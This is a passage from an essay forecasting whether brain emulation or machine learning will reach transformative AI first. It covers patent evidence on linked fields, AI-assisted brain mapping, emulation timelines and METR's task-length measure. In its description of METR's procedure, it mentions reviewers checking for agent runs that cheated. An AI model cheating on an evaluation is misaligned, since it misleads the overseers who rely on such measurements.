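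The 28-point gain is of limited use to a forecaster, who doesn't know how fast the neighbouring fields will grow. It may also overstate how much knowledge passes between fields. A recession that cut patenting everywhere would make growth in neighbouring fields informative even if no knowledge had passed between them. The 20-point gain is more relevant, but it was uneven. The network model did better on average in 63% of fields and significantly worse in 18%.

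*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) used the text of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021 to separate two ways a field benefits from others. When neighbouring fields became more inventive, a field produced more within about five years, and then the effect faded. When a field became better connected to other fields, the benefit took more than five years to appear but lasted longer. The two effects mattered about equally in the long run. A burst of progress in AI might therefore give a neighbouring field only a temporary lift, unless people in that field also build lasting connections to AI research.

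All of this evidence concerns patents, and a technology can gain patents without working better. Pichler and colleagues leave open how patenting translates into lower costs, the measure behind most of the forecasts discussed so far. Their list of fields is also fixed, so their model can't represent a breakthrough that creates a new field, as a working brain emulation presumably would. Citations are imperfect too, because according to Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues, applicants sometimes cite strategically, citation habits differ between fields, and much depends on the examiner. The patent studies are decent evidence that related fields speed up and slow down together, but we can't use them to estimate how many years a breakthrough in AI would take off the wait for brain emulation.

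### Hidden bottlenecks

In the patent model, help from any neighbouring field raises a field's growth a little. But a technology with a fixed list of required parts arrives sooner only if the help reaches its bottleneck. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) applied this idea to whole brain emulation, arguing that it depends on a complex network of other technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. A slow technology in the neglected part of the network could hold up everything else, even if nobody thinks it is important.

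Forecasts of single technologies are poor, but Alstott showed that it may be possible to predict bottlenecks even with noisy forecasts. As an invented example, suppose a project needs five parts, which will be ready in 10, 12, 15, 18 and 40 years. A forecaster estimates each date separately, with errors that have a standard deviation of 8 years. The forecaster will still correctly name the last part about 96% of the time, because it is so far behind the others. If the last part were due in 20 years instead, the forecaster would pick it only about 39% of the time, but the mistake would usually matter less, since several parts would be almost as late.

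The example assumes that all five parts are on the forecaster's list, and Alstott's main worry was that they wouldn't be. A forecaster of brain mapping in the 2000s might have tracked the speed of microscopes and missed the work of checking the computer's tracing of the neurons. When the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, studied how to map a mouse brain in 2023, it estimated that this checking would cost more than twenty times as much as taking the images. Few people forecasting brain emulation from neuron counts and chip prices would have listed worm-tracking software either. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes the need for it in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which looks like the easiest animal to emulate because it has only about 300 neurons. A crawling worm swings its head and twists its body in ways that no current software can follow. Researchers have recorded about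 half of its neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely.

Alstott also concluded that work on the bottleneck brings emulation closer at once, whereas speeding up a part that would have been ready in time anyway does not change the date.

### Eth's map of the technologies

Eth drew up a list of five technologies behind the three routes and described how each one helps the others.

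| Technology | Other technologies it helps | Routes that need it directly |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Hardware, nanotechnology, neuroscience | De novo AI |
| Computing hardware | AI research, nanotechnology, neuroscience | All three |
| Nanotechnology | Hardware, neural probes | None |
| Nanoscale neural probes | Neuroscience | Whole brain emulation |
| Neuroscience | Neural probes | Neuromorphic AI, whole brain emulation |

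Researchers can test more AI algorithms on faster computers, and engineers can use better algorithms to design better chips. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, may supply replacements for silicon when it reaches its limits. Faster computers in turn let nanotechnologists simulate new materials before making them. Neuroscientists also use computer models, so they benefit from both hardware and AI research. Eth's article describes AI research helping neuroscience but not the reverse.

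The most distinctive item on the map is the nanoscale neural probe, which did not exist when Eth wrote. Many such probes, placed in a living brain, would record what happens inside and between cells. Eth thought emulation was unlikely without them. Electron microscopes can show the finest structures, but only in dead tissue, so they cannot record activity. Brain scanners such as MRI work on living people, but their images are far too coarse. An electrode on a single cell is precise but covers only that cell or a few around it. Eth argued that much of the brain's work happens at a scale smaller than a cell. Neurons compute within their branches, use some 200 uncommon signalling chemicals besides the ten or so common ones, and can influence each other through electric fields without being directly connected. Neuromorphic AI could do without most of this detail.

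Sandberg and Bostrom had taken the opposite view and proposed to scan dead brains on a large scale, experiment on living neurons in the laboratory, and use each to refine models of the other until the models were good enough.

Progress since 2017 has gone more the way Sandberg and Bostrom proposed. Schons describes a technique that swells dead brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that researchers can see the connections between neurons with an ordinary light microscope. They can then stain the tissue to show which molecules each neuron contains, which gives some of the chemical detail Eth wanted. None of these advances needed nanoscale probes. But Eth was right that recording neurons' activity would be the hard problem. Nobody has recorded every neuron in the brain of any adult animal, and Schons expects that recording a whole mammalian brain cell by cell will remain out of reach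 in the near term. Researchers may have to infer neurons' activity from their structure and chemistry, which Schons calls speculative. If that fails, brain emulation may have to wait for something like Eth's probes.

### AI speeds up brain mapping

The best-documented dependency is that of neuroscience on AI research. The AI software that traces neurons from slice to slice for a connectome sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins pieces of different neurons. People correct these mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

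In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system that takes over much of this work. It tries different ways of joining fragments of neurons. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions scores how closely each proposed shape resembles a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible ones. Schons reports that PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold compared with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. However, the developers tested it on axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals) from one piece of mouse cortex, so it could perform worse on a whole brain.

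A smaller advance shows how directly methods can pass from one field to the other. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes how a Google team trained a generative AI technique on 1,795 mouse axons to turn random clouds of points into realistic neuron shapes. Experts could not tell the artificial fragments from real ones. When the team made a tenth of PATHFINDER's training data artificial, its errors fell by 4.4%. Google released the shape generator as open-source software, so a count of patents could easily miss this kind of transfer.

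Januszewski and Rieger estimate that that 4.4% would save 157 person-years of work on a complete mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the whole job would still take about 3,600 person-years. By the same reasoning, it would have taken close to 300,000 before PATHFINDER. AI has greatly reduced the work, but proofreading is still the slowest step in mapping a brain. *Autoproof* (2025), from another group, reports a program that achieved 90% of the value of one kind of proofreading on a fly's nervous system at 80% lower cost.

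A large speedup in one step of a project produces a smaller speedup overall. Suppose proofreading made up 90% of the work of mapping a brain and became 80 times faster. The remaining 10% would take as long as before, so the project would become only about nine times faster. For a similar reason, Schons doubts that AI's help will multiply across the dozens of interdependent steps on the route to emulation. Many of those steps involve handling brain tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. Many experts expect software to solve proofreading in the next few years. The bottleneck would then move to recording living brains, where AI has so far helped less.

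### How much has neuroscience helped machine learning?

Neuroscience certainly helped early AI. The idea that a network can store information in the strengths of its connections came from the study of the brain. The modern computer also came partly from that study. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann's 1945 report on how to build a computer cited only one work, a paper on the logic of nerve cells.

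Researchers disagree about whether neuroscience still helps machine learning. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) argues that breakthroughs in neuroscience still consistently drive progress in the field. Its main examples are convolutional networks, which recognise images by looking for the same features all over a picture, and attention, the central operation of the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) also likens attention to processes in the cortex, and adds the example of reinforcement learning, which resembles how the brain handles rewards.

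A similarity doesn't show that one field learned from the other. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) traces the history of two of these examples. Convolutional networks descend from a 1980 design by Kunihiko Fukushima, who drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats. Fukushima assumed that the cells in a layer are identical copies, each responding to a different part of the image, although Hubel and Wiesel had reported that the cells differ in size and shape. This unrealistic assumption made the networks practical, because identical cells can share the same settings, which leaves far fewer numbers to learn.

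Reinforcement learning has a similar history. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of animal learning in 1981 and a much better one in 1990, based on largely the same experiments. In between, Sutton had worked out an algorithm that learns from the difference between successive predictions. Gershman argues that if the animal data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, the two would have found it in 1981. The discoveries linking it to dopamine came later still. He concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience. He thinks neuroscience is more useful as a check, because an algorithm that engineers invent and neuroscientists then find in the brain is probably a good one.

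The case for attention looks weaker still. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) likens a transformer's attention to "covert attention", in which a person attends to something without looking at it. The Transmitter counters that a transformer's attention only scores how strongly each pair of words is related, using a multiplication that real neurons could perform only awkwardly, if at all. Transformers also have no internal sense of time, and they replaced recurrent networks, which were closer to the brain. The Transmitter's argument is more convincing because it addresses how the mechanism works, while the comparison to covert attention relies on a similar name and general purpose.

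Although *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* argues for more exchange between the fields, it finds that fewer new ideas have come from neuroscience in recent years as developers turned to more data and larger computers. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that AI papers had come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. Those fields are related to neuroscience but distinct from it, and the analysis predates today's large language models, though its finding agrees with the historical evidence. A breakthrough in neuroscience next year would probably speed up machine learning only slightly, but it might help neuromorphic AI a great deal.

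### What the links do to an order forecast

If two routes depend on the same input, such as chips, their arrival dates are correlated, which makes the slower route less likely to come first. But improving that input brings a route forward only if the input is holding that route back. Schons thinks the main obstacle to emulating even small brains is currently a lack of biological data. Cheaper chips would therefore bring de novo AI forward more than emulation.

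Emulation and neuromorphic AI both depend on neuroscience, so they are likely to arrive closer together. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought AI could speed up both. But AI may not help them equally. A tool such as PATHFINDER, which mainly supplies details of the brain, favours emulation.

Most of the help between AI research and emulation now goes from AI research to emulation. Suppose that in the two-field model, emulation (field 1) draws equally on both fields, while AI research (field 2) draws only on itself. AI then grows at 5%, as it would alone, and emulation grows at 3% instead of 2%. If AI research effort speeds up so that AI grows at 8%, emulation's growth rises to 4%. As long as *β* is below 1, such a speedup adds less to emulation's growth rate than to AI's.

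The new rates can shorten AI's lead in years without making it less secure. Suppose that at the old rates AI would have reached its threshold in 10 years and emulation in 40, and that at the new rates they take about 6 and 30 years. Emulation's date moves by more years because it had further to go, so the gap narrows from 30 years to about 24. But emulation now takes about five times as long as AI, up from four times.

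The earlier formula for order can also estimate how a one-way link changes the odds. In the second invented case, where A is expected in 15 years and B in 25, B had a 19% chance of arriving first. If help from A brings B's expected date forward by three years, that chance rises to 27%. But that help depends on A progressing well, so the two dates are now correlated. With *ρ* at 0.5, B's chance falls to 21%, only two percentage points higher than without the link.

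The same three years would matter less in a more one-sided race. In the first invented case, where A is only 6 years away, they would raise B's chance of arriving first from 3% to 6% if the arrival dates stayed independent. Eth argued similarly that better probes would do more to put emulation ahead of neuromorphic AI than to put neuromorphic AI ahead of de novo AI, because he expected emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive closer together.

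Using a correlation also means assuming that good and bad news about AI have equal and opposite effects on emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions that progress and stagnation in deep learning may not affect emulation symmetrically. If machine learning stalled tomorrow, brain mappers would keep PATHFINDER and their other existing tools. Emulation would lose only the help that future AI progress would have provided, and it would have more time to catch up. Emulation therefore probably has its best chance of coming first if AI gets good enough to trace neurons and then stops improving for decades.

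AI that can do a neuroscientist's whole job might speed up emulation much more. By then, though, de novo AI would be transformative or close to it, so emulation would arrive sooner with little effect on which came first.

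## When could whole brain emulation arrive?

To emulate a brain, researchers need recordings of its neurons at work, a map of how the neurons connect, and a model that combines the two and runs on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues found that all three advanced a great deal between 2008 and 2025. But they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even including those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

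### Recording neurons at work

Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A modeller wants to know when each neuron spikes, and in response to what. Electrodes pushed into the brain can time individual spikes precisely, but they pick up only the cells along their path and damage tissue. The largest electrode recordings captured a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and several thousand in 2025. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film them through a microscope. The number of neurons recorded this way has grown from a few thousand to about a million in the cortex of a mouse, but in many types of neuron the glow changes too slowly to show every spike. Voltage imaging, a newer optical method, is fast enough to catch single spikes and can now record tens of thousands of neurons,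 though only for short periods.

To compare such different methods, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons in a recording by the number of readings per second from each neuron, capped at 200. By this measure, recording has improved about 100-fold since 2008, or roughly 30% a year. The table applies the same multiplication to figures from Schons.

| | Neurons | Readings per second from each | Total readings per second |
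|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Best optical recordings today | 1 million | 20 | 20 million |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

Recording a whole mouse brain would require 700 times today's best recording rate, and a human brain 860,000 times. If the rate kept improving by 30% a year, it would be high enough for a mouse around 2050 and for a human in the mid-2070s. But the trend may not continue that far. Microscopes cannot image neurons deep inside a large brain, and electrodes dense enough to reach them all would destroy much of the tissue they were meant to record. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that physics may limit how many neurons can be recorded at once.

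Even in small animals, nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in a brain at once while catching every spike. The nearest attempt, in larval zebrafish, covers about 80% of the brain. Such recordings usually take 1 to 30 readings a second, last minutes or hours, and require the animal's head to stay fixed. In every species, the longest recordings cover at most about a hundredth of the animal's life. Recordings also miss most of the brain's chemistry, because researchers have sensors for only a few of the hundreds of chemicals that change how neurons respond.

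A project announced in November 2026 will record from people without surgery. Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 volunteers over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). They will do tasks such as watching a scene and describing it, first in one kind of scanner and then in another. Powerful MRI scanners will locate activity to within about a millimetre by tracking blood flow and oxygen, and magnetic sensors will time it to within about a millisecond. The team will then train an AI model to predict how a brain responds to new sights, sounds and tasks.

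A millimetre is very coarse for emulation. Researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex found about 16,000 cells, so a single MRI reading blends the activity of thousands of neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes a "super-resolution" hypothesis: a model that has to match both kinds of scan and the volunteers' behaviour might end up more detailed than any of its data and rival recordings from implanted electrodes. The team has yet to test this. The difficulty is that many different patterns of spikes could produce the same scan. Even a model that predicted every scan correctly would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because its training doesn't require it to reproduce the brain's wiring. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether such models will help explain how brains work, according to The Transmitter's *Future of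 AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The project may be valuable for medicine, but it does little to bring emulation closer.

### Mapping the wiring

Researchers finished the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986 after 15 years of work. The computer they had hoped to use was too weak, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. In today's money, the connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, so the cost has fallen by about 12% a year, slightly faster than the price of solar modules has fallen.

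At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. If the cost kept falling 12% a year from $100, it would reach $10 in the early 2040s and one cent in the 2090s. The starting cost is higher for mouse neurons, however. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron, although the Wellcome Trust estimate he cites, $7 billion to $21 billion for the whole mouse brain, works out to only $100 to $300 per neuron.

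This is a poor curve to extrapolate. It is based on three mapping efforts, on worms, flies and zebrafish, plus experts' estimates of current costs, and neurons differ between species. Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives no answer for a record that short. There are also signs that costs are about to fall faster than the trend. Schons thinks new methods have opened a path to mapping a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. He relies on tissue swelling, PATHFINDER's automatic proofreading and protein barcodes. For the barcodes, researchers make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins and then stain the tissue, so that each cell shows up in a distinct colour and software can match its scattered pieces.

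Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at any price. The largest piece that researchers have reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons, of which they have proofread only a small fraction. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Schons estimates the cost of the first human map by multiplying the mouse cost by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion. That is more than a dollar per neuron, over a hundred times his one-cent target.

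In September 2026 an international team published the connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and it is the first to include a fly's brain and nerve cord (the counterpart of a spinal cord) joined through an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at 44 years, even with AI doing much of the tracing. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron. This is about the usual time for proofreading a fly neuron, so the project is no evidence that mapping now takes less labour per neuron.

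A forecaster should also be careful not to count this map twice. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues) had already presented it as a preprint in October 2025, and Zanichelli and colleagues include it in their survey. The map shows only the wiring of one dead animal, with no record of its neural activity.

### Turning a map into a working model

In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of the fruit fly brain from an earlier map of a female's brain. The model has about 140,000 neurons of a very simple kind, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each one adds up its inputs, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. When the researchers fed sugar signals into the taste neurons, activity spread through the wiring and triggered the neurons that make a fly eat. The patterns of activity matched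 recordings from real flies reasonably well. Schons notes that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere.

The San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body in March 2026. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced the result as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A longer technical account followed two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), and it is much more modest. In the demonstration, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

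1. An event in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons. If a leg touches sugar, for example, the leg's taste neurons switch on.
2. The brain model works out how the activity spreads through its connections.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into simple instructions such as turn, walk forward, groom or eat.
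4. Separate controllers carry out the instructions by moving the body's joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

The walking comes from controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies and that Eon adjusted slightly, not from the brain map. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how far the firing of a given command neuron should turn the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons, and Eon uses a handful. The visual system is connected but has almost no effect on what the fly does, so the company calls it "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Neither the announcement nor the technical account explains how Eon measured the 91%.

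The grooming and feeding responses had also appeared in the Berkeley model, which had no body. Eon's contribution was to make the brain model's output change its next input. This is useful engineering, and it suggests that much simple behaviour depends more on wiring than on the fine detail of each neuron. But the company itself warns against taking the fly as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. Eon's fly falls well short of a minimal brain emulation by the criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues, so "uploaded" is too strong a word.

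Newer maps could replace some of Eon's guesswork. The male map includes the nerve cord, which holds most of the neurons that drive the legs and wings and was missing from the female map. Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, this map challenges the idea that a fly's behaviour is centrally controlled. If much of the control is local, a brain model attached to ready-made walking controllers leaves out part of the system that produces the behaviour.

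### Why the worm is still unsolved

Researchers have had a wiring map of *C. elegans* for forty years, and volunteers in the OpenWorm project have been trying to simulate the animal since 2011. The best models can crawl in a realistic zigzag and respond to simple stimuli, but none reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes learning to avoid smells it associates with harm. A lack of computing power cannot be the reason. Schons estimates that a single 1980s chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has 300.

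In one experiment described in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they are not connected to. A modeller who had only the map would get many of these responses wrong. Recordings of spontaneous activity help, but several model settings can often fit the same recording. To choose between them, researchers need experiments like this one that disturb one neuron and measure the effect on the others.

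Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data is the main limit on brain models. They want data on wiring, activity and chemistry from a single animal, but such datasets are extremely rare. The most ambitious comes from a larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it responded to a series of tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading was unfinished when Schons described the project in 2026.

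Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation, argues instead that maps have improved so much that the main challenge is now to build working models from the data and check them. This view has some merit, because the field has no agreed test of whether an emulation is any good. But research on the worm suggests that Zanichelli and colleagues are closer to the truth for now, since modellers have an excellent map of the worm's nervous system but still lack the measurements to set up a model properly. If someone records every neuron in a freely moving worm and the models still fail, Carboncopies will have the better case.

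Models of larger brains have to rely on guesses. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The team based the wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's head and gave each neuron about 600 connections on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The team showed that a supercomputer can run a model of that size, though slowly. The simulation provides very little evidence about whether anyone could make such a model behave like a person.

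Learning is perhaps the most serious gap. Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal brain emulation to grow and prune connections as a living brain does, but most existing models keep their connections fixed or let them change only in limited ways. Andregg concedes that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. An emulated person with the same defect might hold a conversation but could not learn a new job, which would limit their economic use. To model learning, researchers have to know how each kind of connection changes with experience, and a map of a dead brain does not show this because it captures only a single moment.

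### Sandberg's simulation

Emulating a human brain requires all these parts to be ready, so a forecast has to combine several uncertain dates. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculated when emulation would arrive, and repeated the process 100,000 times.

He set four conditions. Computers must be powerful enough to run a brain in sufficient detail, some project must have the money to buy enough of them, a scanner must be able to capture a whole human brain at that level of detail, and neuroscientists must know how to turn the scan into a working model. Each scenario goes through the following steps:

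1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The average is a detailed electrical model of each neuron, which was the consensus at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and the standard deviation is one level on the roadmap's scale. This gives the computing power required.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future for computing. Sandberg took a random sample of past data on computing power per dollar and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as it nears physical limits. The hardware is ready when the budget buys enough power.
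4. Draw the year in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins, at any time in the next 30 years.
5. Draw the time that scanning takes from that start, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10.
6. Draw the time that neuroscience takes from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last part is ready:

*T* = max(*T*(hardware), *T*(scanning), *T*(neuroscience)).

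Suppose that in one scenario, the level of detail and budget drawn make the hardware ready in 2049. Research begins in 2028. Scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2040, while neuroscience takes 30 and is ready in 2058. Emulation therefore arrives in 2058, with neuroscience as the bottleneck.

In the scenarios where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Emulation arrived before 2053 in a quarter of these scenarios, after 2080 in another quarter, and before 2040 in only 2.4%. Hardware was the last part to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

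The median leaves out the 20% of scenarios in which computing levelled off before it was powerful enough for emulation. When they are included, the chance of emulation is 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080. These figures still assume that scanning and neuroscience eventually succeed. Sandberg made that assumption because he saw no way to estimate the chance that they would fail.

Arrival in the simulation also falls short of transformative AI, because it means only a single emulation running at the speed of a living brain, on hardware that may cost as much as $1 billion. Sandberg suggests that emulations would start to compete with human workers at around $1 million each. When hardware is the bottleneck, the first emulation uses the whole budget, so the price may still have to fall by a factor of up to 1,000. That would take up to 20 more years if the cost of computing halved every two years.

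### How much the answer depends on the computing data

Sandberg ran the simulation a second time with a different historical record of computing, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and a third time with an ordinary exponential instead of the S-shaped curve. The assumptions about the brain and the research stayed the same in all three runs.

| | Main run | Nordhaus's data | Exponential curve |
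|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios where hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% | None |
| Median arrival, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 | 2101 to 2129 |
| Commonest bottleneck | Hardware (56%) | Neuroscience (51%) | Hardware |

With Nordhaus's data, the median moves only slightly, to five years earlier, even though the outlook for computing is worse. The most common bottleneck changes from hardware to neuroscience, and hardware's share drops to 32%. The likely reason for the earlier median is that many scenarios with a long wait for hardware now never produce an emulation, so the median excludes them, and the remaining scenarios are mostly ones where the brain turns out to need little computing power. When the failures are included, the chance of emulation by the mid-2070s is only about 37%, and it never reaches 50%.

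The exponential curve delays the median by half a century because it follows the slow average growth of computing over the whole record and misses the faster growth after 2000. This run is probably too pessimistic, since Nagy and colleagues had rejected a constant exponential rate for long records of this kind. Still, choosing between two reasonable-looking curves moved the date more than most disagreements about the brain would.

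Sandberg acknowledged that he had little evidence for the other inputs, and described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. His guesses about scanning now look optimistic. He assumed it would take about ten years from a serious start, by analogy with the Human Genome Project, and set no limit on its budget, whereas Schons estimates that a human map would cost $100 billion. The model also has no separate condition for recording living brains, which is now the hardest problem according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At best, recording comes under neuroscience, as part of checking a brain model against experiments. Alstott's warning about parts missing from the forecaster's list applies here.

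If data are the bottleneck, as the 2025 survey concludes, hardware should be the last part to be ready much less often than in Sandberg's main run, which would also affect how much warning people get. Emulation would not necessarily come sooner. In the simulation, scenarios limited by scanning or neuroscience tend to arrive earlier than those limited by hardware, but partly because Sandberg assumed that serious research would begin by 2044. If hardware is not the limit, the forecast depends almost entirely on that assumption and on his guess about how long neuroscience will take, which are the two inputs with the least data behind them.

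### Other published dates

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) asked whether emulation would arrive by 2063. They listed four requirements: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. They were most uncertain about whether engineers would develop tiny probes to record inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties. In the one they thought most likely, emulation arrives by 2063 and people use it in a moderately cooperative way.

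The date is almost the same as Sandberg's median, but it is a weaker claim because it comes from the most likely of four scenarios, which could have a probability well below one half. The probes they had in mind, the same kind that Eth later put on his map of technologies, still do not exist. If the probes are as important as they thought, twelve years without them makes the date less likely. If progress with dead tissue has made the probes unnecessary, the date may still hold, but it needs a different justification.

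Schons's forecast is the most recent and predicts the earliest arrival. He expects a well-tested emulation of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years, probably after an investment of about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer, the human 20 to 50 years longer, and the costs could be ten times as high. His range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to about 2100, which covers the middle half of the results from Sandberg's main run.

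Schons's optimistic date requires more than current trends continuing. If recording grows by 30% a year, it would not cover a whole human brain until the 2070s, so a date in the 2040s depends on learning to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. His budget of tens of billions is also below his own estimate of $100 billion for the first human map, so mapping has to become several times cheaper. Both could happen, and the recent fall in the cost of proofreading shows that mapping can get cheaper quickly. But each step in his plan depends on the one before, and nobody has completed the first.

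The forecasters also differ in what they count as success. Eth, Foust and Whale meant a copy of a particular person, with memories and skills intact. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. Even if that emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as he forecasts, the kind that Eth, Foust and Whale described could still be decades away at that point.

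## How close is machine learning to being transformative?

Forecasters of de novo AI have far more data than forecasters of brain emulation. Companies release new models every few months, and outside groups test many of them. The tests give a good picture of what AI can do under test conditions but are much less informative about how close it is to causing anything like an industrial revolution.

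### Computing power and algorithms

One of the longest records in machine learning covers the computing used to train models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates this for each notable model, either from the size of the model and its data or from the number of chips and the training time. In 2024 the group found that the computing used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

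Progress in algorithms is harder to observe, so researchers estimate how much computing models from different years would need to predict text equally well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amount needed had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. Together, the two trends increase effective computing, meaning computing adjusted for better algorithms, 11- to 14-fold each year.

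Both estimates predate today's models, and the second leaves out the gains from rewarding models for completing tasks. Neither estimate measures what a model can do with that computing power, so forecasters also need a measure of performance.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work through many steps, by the length of the tasks they complete. The length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

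1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

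The curve has the form

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. If *β* were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It solved about a third of them in every attempt, failed another third in every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

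METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

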